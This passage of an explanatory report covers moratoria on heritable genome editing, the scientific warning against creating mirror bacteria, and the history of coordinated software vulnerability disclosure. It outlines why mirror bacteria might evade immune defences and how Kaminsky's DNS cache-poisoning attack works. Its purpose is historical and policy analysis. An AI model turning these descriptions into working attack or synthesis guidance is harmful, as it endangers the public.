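The summit's organisers, again led by Baltimore, condemned the experiment but did not call for a ban. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee* (2018) repeated that clinical use was irresponsible at that time, but said it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. The organisers wanted standards for evidence and for practitioners' competence, and an international register of experiments. These safeguards would have been useful, but anyone hoping to edit embryos could also conclude from the statement that permission was coming.

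In March 2019 a group from seven countries, led by the geneticist Eric Lander, asked governments for a firmer commitment. Governments would voluntarily promise not to approve any clinical use of heritable genome editing for a fixed period, and the group suggested five years. Progress Educational Trust's *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* reports that Lander had helped to write the 2015 statement and that the group included two leading developers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. According to *One Week Later*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaigning group, a country that later wanted to allow a particular use would have to give public notice, consult other countries, justify the use and establish that its own society broadly agreed. The proposal did not cover laboratory research or the treatment of existing patients.

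Charo, who had helped write the 2017 report, doubted that He Jiankui would have stopped just because a committee called for a moratorium. She is probably right, but a plain prohibition might have changed what others did. Quake, for example, advised him to seek ethical approval, which makes sense only if approval could have made the experiment acceptable. Under a moratorium, an approval letter would have been a sign that something had gone wrong.

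Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, had spoken to He Jiankui about embryo editing, as had his father, William Hurlbut. The younger Hurlbut blames the scientific leaders for failing to draw a clear enough line, and attributes this failure to the practice, also followed at Asilomar, of letting a small group of experts decide how society should govern their field. Richard Hynes, another author of the 2017 report, replies that nothing in it permitted the experiment, and that its authors had asked for government regulation as well as self-regulation.

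A moratorium would also need to apply to businesses. In August 2017 He Jiankui asked a consultant to find investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism", based in China or in Thailand, where the rules might be looser. In March 2019 MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* reported that other groups wanted to use the technology to enhance people.

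In 2025, as companies entered the field, societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. The five-year moratorium proposed in 2019 would already have expired. The societies could influence the scientists and doctors a company might want to hire, but they had no power over the company itself. A company can also move to a country that permits the work, so such a moratorium depends on national laws as well as professional disapproval.

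### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror organism would reverse them all. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it changes organisms in small steps and would have to reverse many molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

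In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), summarised a 299-page technical report. Some of them had hoped to create such bacteria one day, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. The group included David Relman and Tom Inglesby, who had both taken part in the bird flu disputes.

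A laboratory might first learn to assemble an ordinary bacterium from synthetic DNA, proteins and fats, then repeat the process with mirror versions of the parts. The resulting bacterium could probably grow outside the laboratory, since common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might not respond to it properly. In experiments, cells have had difficulty cutting up mirror proteins, a step that normally helps the body mount a defence, and these proteins have not reliably triggered antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut. The immune system normally kills them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying until they killed the host.

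Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections across a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not think containment solved the problem. Researchers could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard, and someone with the contained bacteria could remove it fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

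"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with biocontainment measures, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Unlike the 2015 statement on heritable editing, it did not make social consensus a condition for proceeding.

### How large is the danger?

Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, found that experts disagreed widely. One was "terrified" of an escape, while another did not take the threat seriously because nobody had come close to making mirror life. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, stressed how hard it would be to build a whole set of compatible mirror enzymes, genes and membranes. He added that nobody knows whether the result would survive outside tightly controlled conditions.

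The difficulty of making mirror bacteria affects how soon the danger might arrive, not how bad it would be. Robinson's second point is more important, because the existing experiments used mirror molecules rather than living mirror cells. Organisers of a Singapore meeting on mirror life acknowledge in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* that many of the feared effects are extrapolations. Some, such as unchecked spread, cannot be confirmed without making the organism.

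The norm against creating mirror bacteria is hard to lift because the most direct test of their danger would be to create them. Researchers can still learn more about the danger by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, as Adamala and colleagues suggest. The case for waiting holds even if their worst scenario is unlikely, because the possible harm is vast and irreversible and the known benefits of a living mirror bacterium are small. Such bacteria might make mirror drugs more cheaply, but chemists can already make mirror molecules in other ways.

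### Where should the line be?

Those molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one "right-handed" amino acid, the reverse of the kind in natural proteins. One of them, etelcalcetide, treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients. Adamala and colleagues therefore proposed different treatment for different stages of the work:

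| Work | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Mirror proteins and RNA for drugs or research tools | No new restrictions |
| Synthetic cells of ordinary handedness | Most work should continue |
| Buying the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA | Consider monitoring purchases |
| Making a full mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Prevent |
| Trying to create a mirror bacterium | Do not permit or fund |

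The Singapore organisers report that scientists have not agreed how far short of a living mirror organism research should stop. Better methods for making long mirror proteins help drug developers but would also help someone building a mirror cell. Research on ordinary synthetic cells raises the same difficulty. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The work did not involve mirror life, but similar methods might one day work with mirror parts. The organisers suggest closer scrutiny as a project combines more of the abilities needed to make a mirror cell. This would spare most useful research, but someone would have to notice when separate projects were beginning to provide those abilities between them.

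### From a warning to a rule

The scientists who published the 2024 analysis invited others to challenge it. Meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, the latest on 28 and 29 September 2026. In March 2026, scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and called for a worldwide moratorium.

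The U.S. Government ban on federal funding followed in July. The policy names the creation of mirror organisms but does not mention mirror genomes or sets of mirror proteins. Officials may therefore have to decide case by case whether work on those components carries a substantial risk of producing an organism, a question on which scientists disagree. The ban does not apply to privately funded work.

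Three days after the government released the policy, the research organisation RAND published a broader plan, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). It argues that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because there may be few warning signs and no effective defence afterwards. It calls for the United States to work with China on shared risk assessments and to promise not to build mirror life, even if it suspects another country is doing so. It recommends openness because secrecy would be impractical and make rivals suspicious. The promise is easier to defend than most unilateral restraint, since an organism that attacked life everywhere would endanger the country that made it. But Kalra and colleagues recognise that a government might think it could control such an organism as a weapon, and that some scientists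 might reject the warning. In another RAND paper, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) propose that governments lead public communication and prepare for objections and mistakes.

### A norm nobody can yet break

No one is known to have made a mirror organism since the warning, but the norm has hardly been tested, because no one is yet able to make one. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that the ability was probably at least a decade away, and Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, also from RAND, put it at ten to thirty years. The Singapore organisers warn that progress in synthetic cells, and perhaps in artificial intelligence, could bring it sooner. By contrast, the tools for editing embryos already existed when the 2015 summit met, and He Jiankui broke the norm against heritable editing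 within three years.

The best evidence of restraint so far is that some scientists gave up a goal of their own. They did so while success was still remote, which made the sacrifice smaller, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that mirror bacteria appear to offer little benefit. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a living mirror cell. The norm will face its first serious test if one of them, or a newcomer, gets close to succeeding. Some of the 2024 authors wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and that, once the technology existed, it was hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person from using it.

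## The incidents that led software security to coordinated disclosure

Biologists can still hope that nobody will ever build a mirror organism, but the flaws that computer security researchers study are already in products people use, and anyone with a copy of the software can look for them. Security researchers have therefore argued mainly about whom to tell and when. Most now tell the vendor (the company or group that maintains the product) first and the public later. It took them more than twenty years to settle on this, after trying secrecy, immediate publication and lawsuits.

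### The Morris worm and the first coordinator

On the evening of 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without anyone having to open or install it. Within 24 hours it had reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to *The Morris Worm*. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a timeline from a security company, notes that the worm took advantage of weak passwords and several known vulnerabilities. But few people knew about such flaws. Hackers, engineers and security staff mostly passed the information around among themselves, as Shepherd (2003) describes in *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?*

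Two officials at DARPA, the US military research agency that had funded much of the early internet, proposed a permanent emergency team. One of them, William Scherlis, later told Communications of the ACM that the worm marked the point "when scale overtook trust". According to Claims Journal (2015), DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on 14 November, and the two agreed to set up the team there. It became the Computer Emergency Response Team, later the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC).

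In its announcement of CERT, DARPA (1988) compared the worm to a biological virus and argued that no single organisation could keep enough experts to respond alone. CERT would maintain a network of contacts and coordinate efforts to find and repair vulnerabilities. But it could not make vendors repair anything, and it usually waited for a patch before issuing a public advisory, so a vendor that did nothing could keep a flaw quiet for years.

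Many readers were dissatisfied with the advisories, which listed the affected product and where to get a patch but often left out what was wrong. This was little use to someone running a modified version that the vendor did not support. Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, complained that he often finished reading an advisory without knowing what the bug was. Private mailing lists had a similar weakness. On Zardoz, an invitation-only list that began in 1989, cautious members only hinted at new bugs, and others replied that the list was useless unless people gave details.

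### Bugtraq and the case for full disclosure

In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list that anyone could read, partly out of frustration with CERT. It became the centre of a movement for full disclosure, which means publishing all the details of a vulnerability immediately, whether or not a patch exists. Some supporters used the term more loosely. Jeremy Rauch, a founder of the company that later ran Bugtraq, wrote that many contributors told the vendor first and that the list encouraged them to.

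Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, argued against handling flaws quietly. The honest person who reports a flaw may not have been the first to find it, and attackers sometimes have an exploit for months or years before the vendor hears of the problem. Exploits also tend to surface while the vendor is working on a patch. Rauch therefore thought people were better off knowing about a flaw even if it had no patch, because they could at least switch off the vulnerable service. He gave no figures for how often attackers found flaws first, although his argument depends heavily on that number.

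Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this reasoning to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy has obtained its design. They add that publishing a flaw teaches other designers to avoid it. Rauch claimed that this had already happened with buffer overruns, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and lets an attacker overwrite its memory. He wrote that public discussion had reduced new exploits of this kind from ten a week to a trickle. He was too optimistic, since Code Red, Slammer and Blaster, three of the most damaging worms of the next few years, all used buffer overruns, and Cencini, Yu and Chan (2005), in *Software Vulnerabilities*, still counted these as the most common type of vulnerability.

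Rauch admitted that full disclosure put dangerous code into irresponsible hands. People who could not write an exploit, whom security professionals called script kiddies, could now download one and run it. In a July 2000 talk reported in ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, security engineer Marcus Ranum said, "Full disclosure is creating armies and armies of script kiddies." Researchers also had selfish reasons to publish quickly, since, as Cencini and colleagues point out, credit for announcing a flaw first helps win jobs and customers.

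Bugtraq nevertheless gave researchers leverage over vendors that CERT had lacked. A vendor could ignore a private report, but a public one embarrassed it, and its customers wanted to know when the patch would arrive. Scott Blake, an executive at the security firm BindView, wrote in SC Media that disclosure had historically been needed to get vendors to fix problems.

### Two policies from opposite sides

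By 2000 some vendors were complaining that researchers never gave them a chance to respond. A researcher who called himself rain forest puppy answered on Bugtraq in June with *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, a set of rules for his own conduct. After receiving comments, he published a second version in October, which he described as "less stringent on timeframes, more stringent on communication" (*Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*).

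Rain forest puppy's policy gave the vendor five working days to reply to a report. If no reply came, the researcher should publish. If the vendor did reply, the two would agree on a date, and the researcher would delay for as long as the vendor had good reasons. The vendor had to send an update at least every five working days, according to the text reproduced by ILIAS, an open-source software project. If it fell silent for longer, the researcher could publish. The vendor could thus take months over a difficult patch if it kept in touch. Rain forest puppy insisted that nobody else had to follow the policy, writing that November that it was "only one suggested way" of dealing with a vendor.

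CERT/CC was moving in the same direction. From 9 October 2000, it would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It could publish earlier if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the repair required changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. It still refused to distribute exploits, because in its experience they harmed far more people than they helped (CERT/CC, 2000). Publishing flaws without waiting for a patch offered a less harmful way to put pressure on vendors. CERT/CC explained that if nobody disclosed flaws responsibly, people who found them often felt they had to go public "to coerce the vendors", frequently with a working exploit.

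### The worms of 2001

In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines running Microsoft's web server in under 14 hours. Nimda followed in September. In October Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed the security community for helping criminals. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), he argued that Code Red, Nimda and three other recent worms had all used vulnerabilities for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. Some of the worms contained the same code as the instructions, and even the same file names.

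Culp also argued that publishing exploits had no compensating benefit. Administrators do not need to know how a flaw works to install a patch, he wrote, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin. He added that exploits had not frightened users into protecting themselves, since the worms spread even though patches had already been available, in some cases for a year. If openness led to attacks, he warned, vendors would "have no choice but to find other ways" to protect their customers, by which he presumably meant telling the public less.

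Culp's critics were scathing. The Register (2001) summarised his essay as a request not to publish anything that made Microsoft look bad. Elias Levy, Bugtraq's longtime moderator, answered Culp's comparison with shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema by saying that the cinema was on fire. Shepherd made the more practical point that administrators sometimes use exploit code to find vulnerable machines on their networks or to check that a patch works. Blake reported another reply, that some worms had used unpublished vulnerabilities.

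The copied code is good evidence that publication made the worms easier to write, but it supports a narrower rule than Culp's rhetoric suggested. Patches already existed, so keeping the flaws secret until the vendor was ready would not have stopped these worms. Withholding the exploit code might have helped. The researcher David Litchfield began to question whether publishing sample exploit code was worth the harm after the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 machines within minutes in January 2003. He had demonstrated an exploit for the flaw at a conference the previous summer, and later realised that the worm's author might have used his code as a template.

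### A standard without agreement

Culp had promised to seek agreement across the industry. In November 2001 Microsoft and five security firms announced three principles: researchers should work with the vendor on a patch before going public, nobody should ever publish an exploit, and technical details should stay private for 30 days after the patch.

Three months later, Steve Christey of the MITRE Corporation and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake submitted a fuller proposal, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (2002), to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Christey acknowledged in *it's all about timing* (2002) that much of the proposal came from RFPolicy, but it added duties for vendors. Christey and Wysopal also wrote that a coordinator such as CERT/CC should settle disputes, and that researchers should allow more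 time to a vendor acting in good faith. They warned vendors and customers not to assume that withholding details would prevent an exploit, because an attacker can compare the patched program with the old one to find what changed.

| Proposal | Time for the vendor | What the researcher keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy 2.0, October 2000 | 5 working days to reply, then as long as it has good reasons and keeps in touch | Left to the researcher |
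| CERT/CC, October 2000 | 45 days, with exceptions | Exploits |
| Microsoft and security firms, November 2001 | No fixed period | Exploits permanently; details for 30 days after the patch |
| Christey and Wysopal, February 2002 | 7 days to reply and 30 to attempt a patch, with extensions | Details for up to 30 days after the patch |
| Organization for Internet Safety, July 2003 | Typically 30 days | Details for a further 30 days |

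The proposals differed mainly in their timetables. The IETF draft lasted only a month, and the two men withdrew it in March after members objected that the organisation dealt with technical protocols rather than human conduct. McWilliams (2002), in *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water*, quotes Christey's admission that there seemed to be no way to reach consensus. Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian researcher who often published flaws in Microsoft products, had objected that the standard would let vendors call researchers "irresponsible" and distract attention from their own bad software.

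Vendors then wrote their own rules. In July 2003, the Organization for Internet Safety, a group of 11 software and security companies led by Microsoft, published guidelines. They recommended two 30-day periods, according to OODA Loop. IT World Canada reported criticism that the guidelines had almost no support outside the vendors. In eWeek's *OIS Fights Internet Danger*, Dave Aitel, who ran a small security company, alleged that the group wanted to get rid of researchers who would not comply and would eventually ask Congress to make its rules law.

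The security companies had conflicts of interest too. In 2002, Internet Security Systems (ISS) drew heavy criticism for its handling of several flaws, including one in the Apache web server that attackers had been using for more than four months before a patch came out. ISS responded by publishing a policy that promised to tell the vendor first and its paying subscribers one day later, though Shepherd noted that those subscribers could include attackers.

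### Lawsuits and safe harbours

Vendors that disliked publicity could also go to court. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that restricts ways of getting round copy protection, gave them a powerful legal tool. In 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had come to Las Vegas for the DEF CON hacker conference, for helping write software that unlocked Adobe's electronic books. Protests followed, and in 2002 a jury acquitted his employer.

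In July 2005 Michael Lynn was due to show at the Black Hat security conference how an attacker could take control of the Cisco routers that direct much of the internet's traffic. His employer, ISS, had approved the talk but then withdrew its approval. Cisco had his slides cut from the printed conference materials and seized the CDs that contained them. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. Cisco and ISS sued, and he agreed not to discuss the material again, but by then copies of the slides were circulating online and the dispute had brought a specialised talk international news coverage.

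Three years later, three MIT students planned a DEF CON talk on the Boston subway's ticketing system, including a way to rewrite a ticket so that it held more than $600. They had met with the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority beforehand and said they would leave out the details a fraudster would need. The authority sued and obtained a restraining order that stopped the talk, but it attached the students' confidential report to its public complaint, revealing more than the students had intended to. Ten days later, a judge refused to extend the order. Duo notes that the students had contacted the authority only about two weeks before the conference, when researchers normally gave at least a month. Others replied that the authority could have asked for more time.

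Both lawsuits failed to keep the information secret, though Lynn and the students still faced legal trouble. The cases are famous partly because the lawsuits failed. A researcher who quietly dropped a project after receiving a lawyer's letter would seldom have appeared in the news, so nobody knows how often threats worked.

Researchers gradually gained a safe harbour, meaning a promise or rule that protects people acting in good faith from legal action or loss of access. In 2015 the US Library of Congress, which can grant exceptions to the copyright law, granted one for good-faith security research on many consumer devices, and broadened it in 2018. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the main US computer crime law. That policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing.

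Companies can fill part of this gap by promising not to sue. Rainforest, a software testing company, promises in its policy to take no legal action against anyone who reports a flaw and does their best to follow its rules, which include allowing reasonable time for a repair and trying not to leak users' data. Such promises usually cover only the company's own claims, and people can still disagree about who acted in good faith. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and Daniel Spitler used a flaw in AT&T's website to collect the e-mail addresses of about 120,000 iPad users, then alerted the press. A court sentenced Auernheimer to three and a half years in prison, but an appeal court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. Few companies' promises today would protect someone who copied that much personal data.

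### The Kaminsky flaw

In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American researcher, found a weakness in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use. The flaw was in the system's design, so it affected many vendors' products.

When a DNS server needs an address, it sends another server a query labeled with a number between 0 and 65,535. It accepts the first reply with the right number and stores the answer. An attacker can send forged replies, hoping that one with the right number arrives before the genuine answer. Experts had known about this attack for years but thought it impractical, because an attacker who failed had to wait for the stored answer to expire, perhaps a day later, before trying again.

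Kaminsky realised that the attacker need not wait, because the attacker could ask the server about a name that did not exist, such as one with "aaa" added in front of the bank's, and race to answer that. If he lost, he could immediately try "aab". A successful forgery could also change where the server sent later questions about the bank itself, and so redirect all the bank's customers who relied on that server. If the attacker can send 100 forged replies before the genuine one arrives, he wins about one race in 655. At one race a day, success would take nearly two years on average, but at ten races a second it takes about a minute.

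Kaminsky could not report the flaw to just one vendor, and any vendor that patched early might have exposed the others' customers. On 31 March sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters and agreed on the same fix for all their products. The servers would send each question from a randomly chosen port, a second number that a forged reply would also have to match. This multiplied the possible combinations by up to about 65,000. In the example above, the average time would rise from a minute to about fifty days. The fix also revealed little about Kaminsky's discovery, because random ports were already a known defence against forged replies in general.

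The participants kept quiet for more than three months, and on 8 July the vendors released their patches together. Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw at Black Hat on 6 August. This second embargo (an agreement to keep a flaw private for a period) was much harder to maintain. Some experts doubted he had found anything new, and criticised him for asking people to install an urgent patch without telling them why. He briefed a few of the sceptics privately, including staff at the security firm Matasano, who then supported him in public.

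On 21 July, thirteen days after the patches, the researcher Thomas Dullien published a nearly correct guess about the flaw on his blog. Matasano had prepared an explanation to publish once the details were public, and it appeared on the firm's blog that day. The company removed it and apologised, but others had already copied it. Two days later, a widely used collection of attack tools included a working exploit. By the end of the month, attackers had misdirected users of an AT&T server in Texas, including the employer of someone who had helped write the exploit.

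The first embargo worked: the patches were ready before the details became public. The second gave administrators thirteen days to install them, instead of the 29 Kaminsky had wanted. The React engineers' second embargo, in 2025, was even shorter. Once Kaminsky had announced that a serious flaw existed, every capable researcher had a reason to look for it, and Dullien came close to finding it without a leak. Briefing the sceptics helped persuade people to install the patches, but it also increased the number of people who could accidentally leak the details.

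The following year, a similar effort failed at an earlier stage. Marsh Ray and Steve Dispensa had found a flaw in the protocol that encrypts web connections, and were working privately on a fix with Google, Mozilla and others. Then Martin Rex, an SAP engineer outside the group, found the flaw independently, which is known as rediscovery, and described it on a public mailing list. Within days there was a working attack against Twitter.

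### "No more free bugs"

Kaminsky had done months of unpaid work for some of the richest companies in the world. In March 2009 three well-known researchers, Alex Sotirov, Dino Dai Zovi and Charlie Miller, declared at a conference in Vancouver that there would be "no more free bugs". They argued that finding flaws took days or weeks of skilled work, that reporting them carried legal risk, and that vendors benefited without paying.

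Other buyers were already paying for exploits. Miller had described in 2007 how he sold one for a common Linux program for $50,000. He had no idea whether the price was fair, because the market was secret. An acquaintance of his lost a sale when the vendor patched the flaw during negotiations. By 2012 a broker who dealt with government agencies was quoting $100,000 to $250,000 for an iOS exploit. Such buyers usually want the flaw to stay unpatched, so the sale leaves everyone else exposed.

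Vendors responded with bug bounties, which are payments to people who report vulnerabilities to them. The browser maker Netscape had offered bounties in 1995, and Mozilla had paid $500 for serious flaws since 2004, but the practice spread quickly after Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010. Microsoft followed in 2013. Most bounties were far below what a government might offer for the best exploits, but they were legal and predictable, and researchers could take public credit. Bounties also gave vendors some control over publication, since a company can make payment conditional on silence. A researcher who needs the money is less free to publish if the repair is slow.

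### Google, Microsoft and the word "responsible"

On 5 June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, told Microsoft about a flaw in the Windows XP help system that let a malicious web page run programs on a visitor's computer. Ormandy said he asked Microsoft to commit to a patch within 60 days and could not get an agreement. On 10 June he published the details with a working exploit, and stressed that he was acting for himself, not for Google. Microsoft objected that five days was not enough even to decide how long a patch would take.

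Attackers were using the flaw within a week, and by the end of June Microsoft had counted attacks on more than 10,000 computers. It released a patch on 13 July, 38 days after the original report and well within the 60 days Ormandy had asked for. Publication probably made Microsoft act faster, but it also exposed customers for a month to an exploit they might otherwise never have faced. Nobody can say whether other attackers had the exploit before it was published.

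Many people called Ormandy irresponsible, the kind of criticism Guninski had predicted. On 20 July Google's security team, including Ormandy, argued publicly that a vendor that left a serious flaw unpatched indefinitely was not acting responsibly either, and proposed 60 days as a reasonable limit. Two days later Microsoft announced that it would replace the phrase "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure".

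Microsoft still wanted researchers to report privately and to publish when the patch came out, but the new term did not imply that anyone who published early was immoral. Duo's summary of the policy also includes a provision for advisories with limited details when a vendor does not respond. In 2014 an international standard set out how vendors should receive reports and announce remedies. This was roughly the vendors' half of what Christey and Wysopal had failed to get through the IETF. The same year Google founded Project Zero, a team that gave every vendor the same 90-day deadline.

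### Why vendors came to cooperate

Before Bugtraq, a vendor that ignored a report saved the cost of a patch, while its customers carried the risk. Once researchers could threaten to publish, vendors had a reason to respond. The threat was credible because publishing took little effort and brought the researcher credit. Publication embarrassed the vendor, angered its customers and forced an emergency repair. A deadline made the threat useful, because the vendor could avoid most of these consequences by fixing the flaw in time.

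Vendors themselves acknowledged the pressure. When reporters asked who would enforce the 2003 guidelines, the Organization for Internet Safety pointed to public opinion. Culp, defending the guidelines for Microsoft, said in eWeek's *Security Experts Tighten Grip on Flaws Process* that they "give the finders options if we stall". His position had changed since 2001, when he described publishing exploits as arming criminals.

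Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from people who took part in the disputes, and other things changed at the same time. The worms of 2001 did so much damage that large customers began demanding better security, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to prioritize security over new features. Automatic updates also made patches cheaper to deliver. These changes help explain why Microsoft improved so much after 2001, but not why RFPolicy and CERT/CC's policy had already made publication conditional in 2000.

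The threat has a serious drawback because users suffer first when a researcher carries it out. It also works poorly on an organisation whose customers cannot leave, such as Boston's only underground railway, or on a vendor that has gone out of business. Some organisations nevertheless include the threat in their own rules. OASIS, a standards body, asks people who find flaws in its systems to keep them confidential for 45 days, and says they may then publish if it has not given them a timetable.

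## The coordinated disclosure process, step by step

Once vendors accepted that outsiders would find flaws in their products, they needed a routine for handling the reports, and two international standards describe one. ISO/IEC 29147 covers a vendor's dealings with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing the remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work in between, investigating the report and repairing the product.

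CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure) distinguishes five roles. A finder discovers the vulnerability, and a reporter, usually the same person, tells the vendor. Deployers run the product and have to install the patch. A coordinator helps the others work together, for example when a vendor doesn't respond or when many vendors share a flaw. In the React case of 2025, Lachlan Davidson was both finder and reporter, and Meta and the React engineers acted as the vendor. The deployers were hosting companies and anyone else running a website on the affected versions.

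### From report to patch

A researcher who tests someone else's system may damage it or break the law, so a vendor should publish a policy on what it allows. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies, recommends that vendors let researchers use a wide range of methods, but only as far as needed to confirm that a flaw exists. Researchers should not copy data or install malware. In return, the vendor should offer them a safe harbour. Davidson had less need of one, because anyone can download React and test it on their own computer.

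The finder then has to reach someone who can act. CISA advises vendors to put contact details in a file called security.txt on their websites and to reply within two or three business days. It also advises keeping reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff might overlook or accidentally reveal them.

Next the vendor checks that the flaw is real. Some reports leave out details that engineers need to reproduce the problem, and others describe a flaw the vendor already knows about. Meta confirmed Davidson's report the day after he sent it.

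The vendor also has to decide how urgent the repair is. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates technical severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how much damage would follow. The React flaw scored 10. A high score does not show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, so CISA also recommends a decision method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which accounts for current exploitation and the consequences for a particular organisation.

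The flaw stays under embargo while engineers write the patch. The researcher can test the patch, and the engineers should look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product. Outsiders will look too. About a week after the React announcement, the team had to announce further, less serious flaws that researchers had found while examining the patched code.

When the patch is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory listing the affected versions and what customers should do. The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. The React flaw is CVE-2025-55182. Authorised organisations, including many vendors, issue these identifiers. Some vendors prefer a silent fix, releasing a new version without mentioning the flaw, but customers are then less likely to install it promptly.

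How a patch is deployed depends on who runs the software. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* explains that a company running its own online service can install a patch before anyone outside knows about the flaw. A company whose customers run the software usually has to tell them about it, and attackers find out at the same time.

### Six events and 70 possible orderings

Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, proposed a way to measure how well all this works. Their model follows six events:

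| Letter | Event |
|---|---|
| V | The vendor learns of the vulnerability |
| F | A fix is ready |
| D | Deployers have installed the fix |
| P | The public learns of the vulnerability |
| X | Someone publishes an exploit |
| A | Someone observes attacks |

Six events can occur in 720 orders, but the model's rules exclude most of these orders. A vendor must know about a flaw (V) before fixing it (F), and the fix must exist before anyone can install it (D), which leaves 120 orders. Householder and Spring also assume that vendors follow the news, so if the public learns of the flaw (P) before the vendor does, V must be the next event. Publishing an exploit (X) tells the public about the flaw, so if X comes before P, P must be the next event.

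CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* lists 70 orderings that satisfy these rules. Counting them by how the news gets out confirms the total:

| How the news gets out | Possible orderings |
|---|---|
| V, then P, then X | 36 |
| V, then X with P immediately after | 15 |
| P with V immediately after, then X | 15 |
| X, P and V in immediate succession | 4 |

In the largest group, V comes before everything except possibly A. F and D can interleave with P and X in six ways, and A can go in any of six places, which gives 36 possible orders. The other groups are smaller because some events must occur together, which leaves fewer places for the rest.

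CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* sets out twelve preferences for the order of these events. Nine of them are that V, F and D should each come before P, X and A. Two more are that the public should learn of the flaw before an exploit appears and before attacks begin, since many deployers must know about a flaw to protect themselves. The last preference, for X before A, reflects the judgement that attackers have a greater advantage when only they have a working method. It is not a recommendation to publish exploits. The best ordering, V-F-D-P-X-A, satisfies all twelve preferences, and the worst, A-X-P-V-F-D, satisfies none.

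JPCERT/CC examined a server that was broken into two days after the React announcement. Meta had learned of the flaw (V) and engineers had written a patch (F) before the public heard about it (P). Cloudflare saw attempts to exploit the flaw within hours (A), before the first real public exploit appeared (X). The server was still vulnerable when the intruder arrived, so deployment (D) came last. If Cloudflare's attempts count as attacks, the ordering is V-F-P-A-X-D, which satisfies eight preferences. For a server whose operators installed the patch before the attempts began, the ordering would be V-F-P-D-A-X, which satisfies ten. The vendor did the same work in both cases, so the difference came from the deployers.

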